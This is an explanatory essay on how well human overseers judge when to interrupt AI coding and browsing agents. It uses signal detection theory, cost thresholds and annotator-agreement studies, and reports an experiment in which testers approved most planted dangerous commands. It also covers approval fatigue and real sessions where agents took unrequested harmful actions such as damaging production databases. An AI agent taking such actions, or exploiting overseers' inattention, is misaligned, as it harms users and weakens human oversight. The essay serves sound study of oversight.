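# How accurately human overseers judge when to interrupt an AI agent

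## The overseer's decision and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by itself over many steps by running commands, editing files, browsing websites or calling other software. Agents make mistakes, some of which do damage, and lawmakers and developers often count on a person to step in. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires that natural persons oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. An overseer here is anyone who can approve, pause, correct or stop an agent while it works, or who reviews its work afterwards. Overseers can err by stopping an agent that was doing fine or by letting a failing one carry on. How often they make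 each error matters to any safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) that relies on a person to step in.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides a small example of the decision. Its documentation reproduces the prompt that appears when the agent wants to run the command `npm test`. The prompt shows the description "Run the test suite", a notice that the command requires approval, and a question about whether to proceed. The developer can say yes, say yes and skip the question for later commands that begin the same way, hand approvals over to an automated check, or say no. Skipping the question carries over to future sessions on the same project, so one answer can approve many later commands that the developer never sees. A "no" normally ends the agent's turn, but if the developer types a reason with it, the agent receives the reason and keeps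 working.

Approving `npm test` is nearly always the right decision. But the command runs whatever script the project lists under the name "test", and the prompt shows only that name. If the agent or a malicious package had changed the script, the same command could delete files or send data elsewhere. The developer has to decide on partial evidence, often in the middle of other work.

### Where people interrupt agents

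An interruption is any act by the overseer that halts or blocks what the agent would otherwise do next, such as refusing the `npm test` prompt. With an approval prompt, the overseer allows or refuses a single action before it runs. In live monitoring, the overseer watches the agent work and can step in at any moment. In after-the-fact review, the overseer judges a finished run from its output and its record of steps, and interrupts by refusing to accept the result.

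There is little evidence on how people divide their effort among these settings. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and sorted what they described into four forms of oversight. Two happen before the agent starts. In "a priori control", developers set limits and standing instructions, such as a list of things the agent may never delete. In "co-planning", they agree on a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces. The other two, real-time monitoring and post hoc review, correspond to live monitoring and after-the-fact review. Approval prompts have no separate category, though the settings that determine how freely an agent may act fit under a priori control.

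The developers rarely watched their agents live. Most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it skimmed. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks were small, since an agent that finishes within a minute leaves little to watch. Developers who did notice trouble mid-run usually noticed it from indirect signs, such as an abnormally long run. Intervening at that point did not always help. One developer found that a redirected agent did not recover, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start over.

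The overseers discussed review after the fact more than any other form of oversight, and they had developed shortcuts for it. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, treated the agreed plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and glanced over summaries. They also tended to trust the agent when it worked in a language or library they did not know. Each shortcut replaces the work with something quicker to check, so a failure that doesn't show up there will get through.

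The participants were experienced, heavy users, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. It may also be out of date. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes newer models as practical to leave running for hours on large tasks. Such long runs give an overseer far more to watch and review.

Live monitoring is easier to see in web browsing. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 400 runs in which 20 people each carried out 20 tasks with a browsing agent they could pause or override. The participants fell into four groups. The first almost never stepped in. The second stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves. The third alternated with the agent throughout, and the fourth made short, early corrections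 and handed control back. Participants stepped in when the agent chose the wrong element or got stuck in a loop, when a page had a menu the agent could not operate, and when they realised they had never told it which brand of toothpaste they wanted. Some also stopped it to prevent irreversible mistakes.

Only some of those interruptions respond to an error by the agent, and people can disagree about whether a given interruption was right. Counting the overseer's errors, however, requires assuming that each of the agent's actions is definitely either acceptable or unacceptable.

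### The four outcomes

Under that assumption, every decision has one of four outcomes. The numbers in the table are for a hypothetical overseer who judges 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful.

| | Harmful or wrong action (10) | Acceptable action (990) |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer interrupts | Right stop: 6 | False stop: about 50 |
| Overseer lets it run | Missed failure: 4 | Right pass: about 940 |

Two rates summarise the table. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions that the overseer interrupts, here 6 of 10 (60%). The false-stop rate is the share of acceptable actions that the overseer interrupts, here about 50 of 990 (5%).

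A false-stop rate of 5% sounds low. Yet this overseer interrupts about 56 times and is right 6 times, so roughly one stop in nine is justified. The reason is the base rate, the share of all actions that are in fact harmful or wrong. If b is the base rate, H the catch rate and F the false-stop rate, then

share of stops that are justified = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

If the same overseer watched an agent whose actions were harmful 10% of the time instead of 1%, more than half of all stops would be justified. If one action in a thousand were harmful, about one stop in 84 would be justified. A developer whose refusals nearly always turn out to be needless may therefore be quite good at judging actions and have a reliable agent.

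Plain accuracy is no better as a guide. The invented overseer is right about 95% of the time, but someone who approved everything without looking would be right 99% of the time. Approval rates also don't show how good an overseer's judgment is unless somebody knows which commands were harmful. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A 97% approval rate would be excellent if 3% of commands were harmful and users refused exactly those, but worthless if they refused commands at random.

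The same overseer can also have very different false-stop rates depending on whether errors are counted per action or per run, which matters particularly when comparing settings. An overseer answering approval prompts makes one decision per action, whereas a reviewer may give one verdict on a whole run. The standard tasks in the study by Guo and colleagues took about seven agent steps each. If errors are independent, an overseer who wrongly stops 5% of acceptable actions would interrupt about 30% of flawless runs of that length and 92% of flawless runs of 50 actions.

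### Sensitivity and criterion

An overseer who catches 90% of harmful actions may read commands well or may refuse nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s, distinguishes the two cases. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it as a framework for studying how people detect errors in AI output, and Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as a signal detection task.

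The theory assumes that each action gives the overseer some amount of evidence of trouble. Harmful actions usually give more than acceptable ones, but the two overlap, so a routine clean-up command can look more alarming than a dangerous one. The theory represents the evidence from each kind of action as a bell curve on a line from "looks fine" to "looks terrible". The curves have equal width, and the one for harmful actions is closer to the "terrible" end. The overseer picks a point on the line and interrupts whenever the evidence exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the overseer's chosen point relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

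Nobody can observe these curves directly, but the two rates are enough to recover both quantities. Let z(p) be the function that converts a share p into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Put the peak for acceptable actions at 0 and the peak for harmful ones at d′, and call the overseer's point k. The false-stop rate is the share of the acceptable curve that lies above k, so k = −z(false-stop rate). The catch rate is the share of the harmful curve above k, so z(catch rate) = d′ − k. Substituting gives

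d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-stop rate)

and, because the midpoint lies at d′/2 and c = k − d′/2,

c = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false-stop rate)]

For the invented overseer, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9, and c is about 0.7. A positive c means the overseer needs a good deal of evidence before interrupting. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the same formulas to language models, follows standard usage in calling a positive c "conservative". The word can mislead in a discussion of safety, because a conservative overseer in this sense lets more of the agent's actions go ahead.

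If the overseer who catches 90% has a false-stop rate of 5%, d′ is 2.9, which is very good. If the false-stop rate is 80%, d′ is 0.4, which is little better than stopping actions at random. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a high catch rate alongside many false stops, although their overseers were language models and not people. Five models checked recommendations, some of which contained a planted error, and caught 99% to 100% of the errors. As the researchers attached longer accounts of the checking supposedly done on each recommendation, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Judged by catch rate alone, that model would have looked nearly perfect throughout. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make the same complaint about research on people who watch for rare signals,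 where a falling detection rate may mean that people perceive the signals less well or only that they have become more reluctant to respond.

In an experiment that Anthropic describes, paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. Without a false-stop rate for the same testers, nobody can tell whether they missed the danger or noticed something odd and approved the command anyway.

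Moving the criterion while sensitivity stays put trades one error for the other. Here is the invented overseer again, with d′ fixed at 1.9 and the same 1,000 actions:

| Criterion c | Catch rate | False-stop rate | Right stops | False stops | Share of stops justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 30% | 0.8% | 3 | 8 | 28% |
| 0.70 | 60% | 5% | 6 | 50 | 11% |
| −0.33 | 90% | 27% | 9 | 266 | 3% |

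Telling overseers to be more careful may only move them down this table, where they make more correct stops but also more false ones. Getting more correct stops without the extra false ones requires a higher d′, which depends on what the overseer can see and understand. Gaube and colleagues list as preconditions that the relevant cues are available and that the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. For `npm test`, showing the overseer the contents of the script would probably help more than a sterner warning.

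When a study contains only a few harmful actions, an overseer may catch all or none of them, giving a catch rate of 1 or 0, where z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual correction, which adds one half to the number of catches and one to the number of harmful actions. With this correction, someone who catches three out of three gets a catch rate of 87.5% rather than 100%, but d′ is still only a rough estimate with so few cases. The assumption that the curves are equally wide is also doubtful for agents, whose harmful actions range from obvious to nearly invisible. When the widths differ, a d′ computed from one pair of rates will partly reflect the criterion.

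### When an interruption is worth its cost

Signal detection theory describes where an overseer has drawn the line. Where the line ought to be depends on what the errors cost. Suppose the overseer, having looked at the evidence, puts the probability of harm at p. Interrupting wastes effort if the action was fine, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × (cost of a false stop). Letting the action run has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss). Interrupting is the cheaper choice when the first product is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

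p > cost of a false stop / (cost of a false stop + cost of a miss)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same rule for automated classifiers, and doctors have long used a version of it to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. The more harmful a miss is, the less suspicion is needed to justify a stop.

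Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) assigns penalties to these errors for a system that decides which of a coding agent's actions to send to a person. The penalty is 1 for sending a safe action, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should never run. Applied to the overseer's own decision, these penalties give a threshold of 17% when the penalty for a miss is 5, and about 2% when it is 50. Turan chose the penalties rather than measuring them, and they strongly affect the results. On a set of 125 deliberately difficult actions, the policy with the lowest penalty was to refer almost everything to a human, and Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would have changed that result.

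The simple formula assigns no loss to a right stop. In practice, dealing with the problem still takes time, and sometimes part of the harm happens anyway. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* accounts for this by subtracting the loss from a right stop from the loss from a miss. In its medical example, the loss is 95 for an undetected cancer, 15 for a detected one, and 5 for a needless intervention, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. If an agent has already sent half of a confidential file when the overseer stops it, the same correction would raise the threshold, because stopping it then prevents less harm.

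The threshold is lower when the harm is irreversible. Anthropic graded harmful agent actions on a scale from 0 to 10 that largely tracks reversibility. Overwriting a scratch file, which the user can fully undo, scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. If someone can find a mistake the next day and reverse it in five minutes, the harm from missing it is about five minutes of work plus whatever went wrong in between. After-the-fact review therefore limits the harm from reversible mistakes, provided that the reviewer notices them, but it can't undo the leak of a secret. If missing such a leak is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and the overseer should refuse even an action that is almost certainly fine.

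The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already adjust to the stakes in roughly this way. One reads and approves every line that goes into a larger system, while another, who builds throwaway prototypes, is happy to let the agent "run wild".

Interruptions can also do lasting damage, however. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts treating malaria with giving chemotherapy. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy because it is so toxic. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could resemble the chemotherapy example if it leaves the records in a worse state than finishing or never starting would have. A false stop then does great harm too, so the threshold for interrupting rises again.

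The threshold also interacts with the base rate, because the probability of harm depends on how common harm was to begin with. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the action is harmful than if it is acceptable. An overseer who wants to minimise cost should therefore interrupt when the likelihood ratio exceeds

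β* = (share of acceptable actions / share of harmful actions) × (cost of a false stop / cost of a miss)

This is the rule in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* with the values of right answers set to zero. With equally wide curves, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of β* divided by d′. For an overseer with a d′ of 1.9 and a base rate of 1%, it works out as follows:

| Cost of a miss (false stop = 1) | Probability threshold | Best criterion c | Catch rate | False-stop rate |
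|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.42 | 7% | 0.04% |
| 50 | 2% | 0.36 | 72% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −1.22 | 98% | 61% |

In the top row, where harm is rare and no worse than a needless interruption, a sensible overseer approves almost everything and misses 93% of the failures, so a low catch rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The invented overseer, with a criterion of 0.7, behaves as though a miss were about 26 times as bad as a false stop. In the bottom row, the same overseer has to block about 600 of the 990 acceptable actions to catch nearly all of the 10 harmful ones, and few people would keep using an agent that was interrupted that often. Where harm is irreversible, an overseer of this sensitivity can hardly keep an agent both safe and usable, and being more willing to press "no" will not change that.

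## What makes an interruption right

It is often unclear which of an agent's actions were wrong enough to stop. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a browsing agent searching for a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem at step 5, and at step 8 it reopened the site and resumed the search. Researchers use four standards of correctness, and whether an overseer would have been right to stop the agent at step 4 depends on which one is applied.

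### Four standards

To make expert labels, people who know the work read the agent's record and mark where someone should have stepped in. Experts who stopped reading at step 4 would probably mark it, since the agent had plainly typed in the wrong place, but those who read on to step 8 might not. A live overseer has to decide without seeing the later steps, so labels made with hindsight can be unfair to them.

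Experimenters can avoid this by planting a failure: they insert an action they know to be bad and check whether the overseer stops it. This works well for a command that deletes a database, because nothing the agent does later will bring the data back. But if an experimenter had planted the mistyped "SEA", every overseer who let it pass would have been scored as missing a failure, including those who correctly expected the agent to notice. The experimenter also knows the right answer only for the planted actions. When an overseer stops something else in the same run, the experimenter needs another standard to decide whether that was a false stop.

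Interruptions are easy to judge by a run's final outcome when the task has an automatic check. An interruption counts as right if the run went on to fail and as false if it succeeded. But this gives every moment of a run the same verdict. If the agent leaked a password before booking the correct flight, the run counts as a success, and stopping it just before the leak counts as a false interruption. Also, when a run is actually interrupted, the outcome it would have had without the interruption is not available to check.

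Under the counterfactual standard, whether an interruption is right depends on what the agent would have done if left alone. A false stop is an interruption of an agent that would have done no harm and finished acceptably. Nobody interrupted the Delta search, so we partly know what would have happened. The agent noticed its mistake, and a stop at step 4 would have saved a few steps at most. This standard comes closest to measuring what the overseer's decision changes, but it is the hardest to apply because someone has to run the agent again from the point of interruption. It also assumes a fixed goal, which is doubtful for users who change their minds partway through a task.

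### Three annotators and one run

Expert labels are useful as a standard only if experts agree. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three trained annotators the 56-action record of a Claude coding agent fixing a bug in astropy, a software library for astronomers. Working independently from the same written rubric, the annotators marked each action at which the agent should have paused, reflected on alternatives or clarified what it was unsure about. Under the rubric, intervention should be the exception.

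They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. All three agreed on none of them, and two annotators agreed on six.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people after allowing for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Annotators A and B gave the same verdict on 48 of the 56 actions, or 85.7%, mostly because neither had flagged the action. Two people who flagged 8 and 6 actions at random would agree on 78.1%. Kappa is therefore 0.076/0.219, or 0.35, the highest of the three pairs. It was 0.09 for A and C, and −0.18, which is worse than chance, for B and C.

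Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among all three annotators at once. It is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. Each action yields three pairs of verdicts, which makes 168 pairs for the run, and 46 of them (27.4%) conflicted. If all 29 flags were shuffled at random among the annotators' verdicts, 28.7% of pairs would conflict on average. Alpha is therefore 0.047, far below the 0.667 that Krippendorff tentatively set as the minimum for reliable data.

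Disagreement on this scale makes error rates nearly meaningless. In the table, which uses Modgil's counts, each annotator in turn is the overseer and another is the standard. Each cell gives the catch rate followed by the false-stop rate.

| Overseer | Judged against A | Judged against B | Judged against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 50%, 10% | 20%, 12% |
| B | 38%, 6% | – | 0%, 15% |
| C | 38%, 25% | 0%, 30% | – |

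By A's standard, Annotator B looks like a passable overseer who is reluctant to interrupt, but by C's standard, B looks worse than useless. Judged by the final outcome, all three annotators did badly, because the agent eventually fixed the bug and every flag was therefore a false stop.

The result comes from three people labeling one run. Modgil picked a run in which the agent struggled for a long time, which may be harder to label than most. One annotator at first flagged 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again with clearer instructions. Matching flags action by action is also a strict test of agreement, because overseers who step in at actions 42 and 44 may be reacting to the same trouble, and after a real stop at 42 there might have been no action 44. An erratum corrects the paper's account of an automated monitor but leaves the agreement figures unchanged.

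Kappa can also be misleadingly low when flags are rare. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of items, yet kappa was 0.07 because they judged nearly everything correct. Rarity doesn't account for Modgil's result, though. A and B both flagged 3 of the 11 actions that at least one of them flagged, and B and C had no flags in common among 21.

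### Narrower questions

People agreed far more closely in *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026), which studies needless questions from an agent. The agent sees a one-line request, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and a workspace of three items. If exactly one draft is addressed to Sam and the agent asks which draft the user means, a fixed rule counts the question as a failure that calls for an intervention. Two people judged 60 of these episodes. They agreed with the rule at kappas of 0.90 and 0.93, and with each other at 0.97.

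This agreement warrants some caution because one of the two annotators was the first author, who could have seen codes that gave away the answers. The other annotator entered three verdicts with the wrong key. Before the researchers corrected these, one kappa was 0.79, still far above 0.05. The task also resembles a planted failure, because the experimenters built each workspace to make the request either ambiguous or unambiguous.

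Annotators seem to agree less as the question gets broader. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, two annotators agreed on all 60 dialogues about whether the agent had asked about eye redness. Their kappa was 0.83 on a question that required them to decide how strictly to apply a threshold. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced developers looked for the decisive step in runs they knew had failed, and their alpha was 0.64 before they discussed the cases.

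The complexity of real agent runs is not enough to explain the disagreement among Modgil's annotators. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) had two team members judge whether an intervention was needed in 200 short excerpts from the runs of web, office and coding agents. The two reached a kappa of 0.89. They had a list of failure types to look for, and any problem had to show up within the last few steps. The excerpts also contained far more failures than an ordinary run would, but this raises kappa only a little. With the same 94.5% raw agreement and flags as rare as Modgil's, kappa would still be about 0.8.

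No study has varied only the breadth of the question, so this remains a plausible reading of very different experiments. Narrowing the question can also leave out problems that matter. Most of the remaining disagreements in the study by Zavattari and colleagues came from questions that offered the user a spurious option, a defect their rule doesn't cover. An overseer watching a coding agent try its fourth fix for the same bug has to decide whether the agent is making progress, and no one has yet turned that into a question with a checkable answer.

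### Errors that agents repair themselves

A stop may not be warranted even when everyone agrees that the agent has made an error. Duan and colleagues compiled ReInBench, a dataset of 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed the web, edited documents and spreadsheets, or worked across several applications. Two language models marked the errors and three researchers checked every one, for a final count of 1,403. An error counted as repaired if the record showed that the agent had removed it, or the obstacle it created, without outside help.

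The agents repaired 725 of the errors, or 52%. They repaired 55% on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78 steps on desktop tasks and 48 on web tasks. In 172 cases the agent got past the error while showing no sign of having noticed it. On a shared set of desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 44% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64%, so newer agents may do better still.

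Given these figures, an overseer should compare the threshold for interrupting with the probability of lasting harm, which is lower than the probability that the agent has made an error. Suppose an overseer is certain that a desktop agent has just erred. Going by ReInBench, the error has about a 45% chance of lasting. If a needless stop is as bad as a lasting error, the threshold is 50% and the overseer should wait. If the error is still there two steps later, the chance that it will last is above 60%, because an easily repaired error would have been fixed by then, and the overseer should step in. On a web task, where 67% of errors last, the overseer should step in at once. If a lasting error is five times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold drops to 17% and the overseer should step in at once on either kind of task.

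Waiting doesn't make sense when the harm is immediate. ReInBench records whether the agent got past an error but doesn't measure the damage done in the meantime. An agent that emails the wrong client and then emails the right one has recovered in a sense, but the first client has still read the message.

Self-repair also lowers the share of stops that prevent harm. The hypothetical overseer in the previous section stopped 56 of 1,000 actions, and 6 of those stops were right. If the agent would have harmlessly repaired half of all its wrong actions, and the overseer couldn't tell which, only about 3 of the 56 stops prevented anything, or one in nineteen instead of one in nine.

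An overseer who could tell which errors will last would avoid much of this waste. Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict this from the goal and up to five recent steps. Its macro-F1 was 73% to 74%, depending on the agent. F1 combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of cases found, and macro-F1 averages it over repaired and lasting errors. Recovery is therefore partly predictable, but the program missed between 25% and 41% of the errors that lasted, so an overseer who relied on it would let many of them through. The study did not test people on the same prediction or carry out any interventions.

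Leaving the agent alone might also help it repair later errors. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 48% of errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agents reuse what they learned, but the types of error that agents have already repaired may simply be easier to repair.

Repairing an error doesn't guarantee success, either. Agents that repaired all their marked errors completed the task 60% of the time. Those that repaired only some completed it 18% of the time, no better than the 21% for those that repaired none. An interruption that looks needless because the agent soon fixed the mistake may therefore have stopped a run that would have failed for another reason.

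### Running the agent both ways

Ji and colleagues applied the counterfactual standard directly. Their program, Sentry, watches an agent and advises it after detecting a failure. At 200 points where Sentry was about to advise the agent, they ran the agent twice from the same state, once with advice and once without. The agent recovered from the immediate trouble in 33.5% of cases without advice and 60.5% with it. The advised run ended with a higher score in 74 cases, a lower score in 25 and the same score in 101.

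Advice therefore helped on balance, but 63% of the interventions didn't improve the result. Sentry's decisions about when to intervene nevertheless matched the experts' labels in 86% of the 200 excerpts. The two figures come from different samples, but the gap makes sense because people can recognise that an agent is in trouble much more easily than they can predict whether stepping in will change how the run ends.

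Comparing a single pair of runs is also noisy, because the same agent may act differently the second time even if nobody interferes. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore adds a placebo, which replays the agent's original action from the restored state and then lets the agent continue afresh. It credits an intervention only with the improvement over this placebo. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates alarms for robots, first checks that the restored state reproduces the original run. It then runs each option four times from a saved state, or 16 times when the result is close. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that such checks may be impossible for models that a company hosts on its own servers. Replay also requires an environment that can be reset, which is why developers of self-driving cars replay safety drivers' interventions in simulation.

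Rerunning the agent reveals harm that the other standards miss. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) paired agents with an automated critic that was very good at telling failing runs from successful ones. When the critic predicted failure, it either undid the last action or added a warning. On a question-answering test, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38% because the critic disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

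Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by pr − (1 − p)d, so intervention helps only if

p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, intervention rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and broke about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d), so it could help only if more than 82% of runs would have failed without it. About 89% would have, and success rose slightly. On the question-answering test, even a perfect critic, which intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, would have raised success by just 4 to 8 percentage points.

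These numbers probably don't carry over to human overseers, because a person who can explain what went wrong should rescue more runs than a generic warning does. The formula still applies to human overseers as far as finishing the task is concerned. An overseer may be right that an agent is failing and still gain nothing by interrupting it, unless the stop prevents damage or the agent can use the correction.

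### Failures without a decisive step

A failed run may not have a single moment when the overseer should have acted. Benchmarks often label one step as decisive. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step, whose correction would have avoided the failure, from the origin, the step where things first went wrong. An overseer's timing could reasonably be judged against either.

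Many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs by customer-service agents in simulated airline and retail settings. They replayed each run to find the first action after which the correct outcome was out of reach. Only 66 runs (11%) had such an action, or 36% of the airline failures and 2% of the retail ones. In the rest, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still achievable. By convention, the label for such a run goes on the point where the agent gave up, usually at or near the end.

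As a result, a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was correct 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of these runs. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only failures where replay had confirmed the decisive step, which left only 38 runs, the best rule based on position alone was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing. This drop was in accuracy at finding the step where a run went wrong. On the separate task of detecting that a run has failed, their best single signal, based on the model's internal activity, ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one 79% of the time.

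The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step ranges from none for one airline agent to 87% in a set of telecom tasks. It also depends on the definition. For a coding agent, 8% of failures had passed a point of no return if that is defined as the point after which the correct fix no longer makes the tests pass. The share rises to 52% if it is defined as the point after which the fix no longer fits the changed files.

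When an agent gives up too early, there is no harmful action for the overseer to block. A catch rate counted per action omits these failures, so an overseer could score 100% at approval prompts while most of the agent's tasks went unfinished. The right interruption is to reject the incomplete result and send the agent back to work, which requires the overseer to notice that something is missing.

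## Missed failures at approval prompts

An overseer who refuses a harmful command at an approval prompt prevents all the damage. In experiments published in 2026, people caught between 14% and 76% of the bad actions they had to approve or refuse. The lowest figure comes from the largest experiment, which also most resembled everyday work with a coding agent.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

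In August 2026 Anthropic announced that "auto mode", in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions, would replace approval prompts as the default in Claude Code on its individual and team plans. To support the change, it published an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor had hired for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the experiment and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one routine prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

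Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers caught only 6 that it would have let through. The margin of error on the testers' rate is about two percentage points either way, so any serious doubt about it has to concern the experiment's design.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. One would expect this drop from approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after approving many of them. Turan, who simulated a tiring reviewer, called for a study of real reviewers, and these two figures are a start. But Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the dangerous command late in a session or how it chose when to show it. Testers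 whose sessions reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the others to begin with, for example by clicking faster.

In real work, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Because the same users reject 39% of plans, Anthropic suspects that many of them approve commands by reflex. That may be true, but even attentive users would probably reject more plans than commands, because people can dislike a proposed way of doing the work for many reasons besides danger.

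Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for harm. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that scored 7 or more on the severity scale, where 7 is equivalent to damage to a production database. The rate was 2.4% for those in auto mode. Manual approval sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

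However, these users chose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval on may do so because they work on systems where more can go wrong. The pipeline may also flag the two kinds of session for different reasons. If it flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage would be lower even if harm were equally common in both. The figures don't give a catch rate, since nobody knows how many harmful commands the users refused. But the figures do suggest that some serious harm gets past manual approval in real work, which an experiment with fake commands cannot establish.

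### The missing false-stop rate

Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused routine prompts. The obvious stand-in for the missing false-stop rate is the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users refuse in real work. The formulas given earlier then yield

d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 − (−1.88) ≈ 0.8

c = −½(−1.10 − 1.88) ≈ 1.5

This would make the testers poor judges who were also very reluctant to refuse. But the result depends heavily on the borrowed number:

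| Assumed false-stop rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 7% | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The last row uses Anthropic's earlier approval figure of 93%, and it halves the estimate.

The 3% is an unreliable estimate of the testers' false-stop rate. It comes from other people doing other work, and users who are protecting their own files have a motive to refuse that the testers lacked. It also includes refusals of dangerous commands and refusals meant to redirect the agent. Only refusals of an agent that was doing fine are false stops, so the true rate for real users must be below 3%. Both points suggest that the testers' rate was also below 3%, and their d′ therefore higher than 0.8. However, many real users have told Claude Code to stop asking about routine commands, so the prompts they still see are probably less routine than the ones the testers saw.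 This makes the comparison harder to interpret.

The decline over a session is ambiguous for the same reason. If the testers refused 3% of routine prompts throughout, d′ fell from 0.9 to 0.2, and they almost lost the ability to tell good commands from bad. If that false-stop rate fell from 3% to 0.5%, d′ didn't change, and they only became more reluctant to refuse anything. The testers' answers to the routine prompts would show which happened.

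Signal detection theory may be the wrong model here. It assumes that the overseer weighs some evidence at every prompt, but Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous, so a tester who read one would presumably have refused it. If the testers refused every dangerous command they read and approved everything else unread, then 13.6% is the share of prompts they read, and d′ doesn't measure their judgment. Clearer prompts should help if people read prompts and misjudge them, but will do little if people don't read them. In that case, the remedy is to show fewer prompts or make people pause before approving.

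Each tester also faced only one planted failure, so the 13.6% catch rate could mean either that everyone has about a one-in-seven chance of catching a dangerous command or that about one person in seven is reliably careful and the rest never look. In the second case, an employer could find the careful people and assign them to review commands. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing each person on several dangerous commands.

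It's unclear whether the setting made the testers more or less careful than ordinary users. They had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Their skill is also uncertain. The article describes them as professional testers, while Anthropic calls them developers in a chart caption. Someone who rarely uses a command line might not recognise a destructive command.

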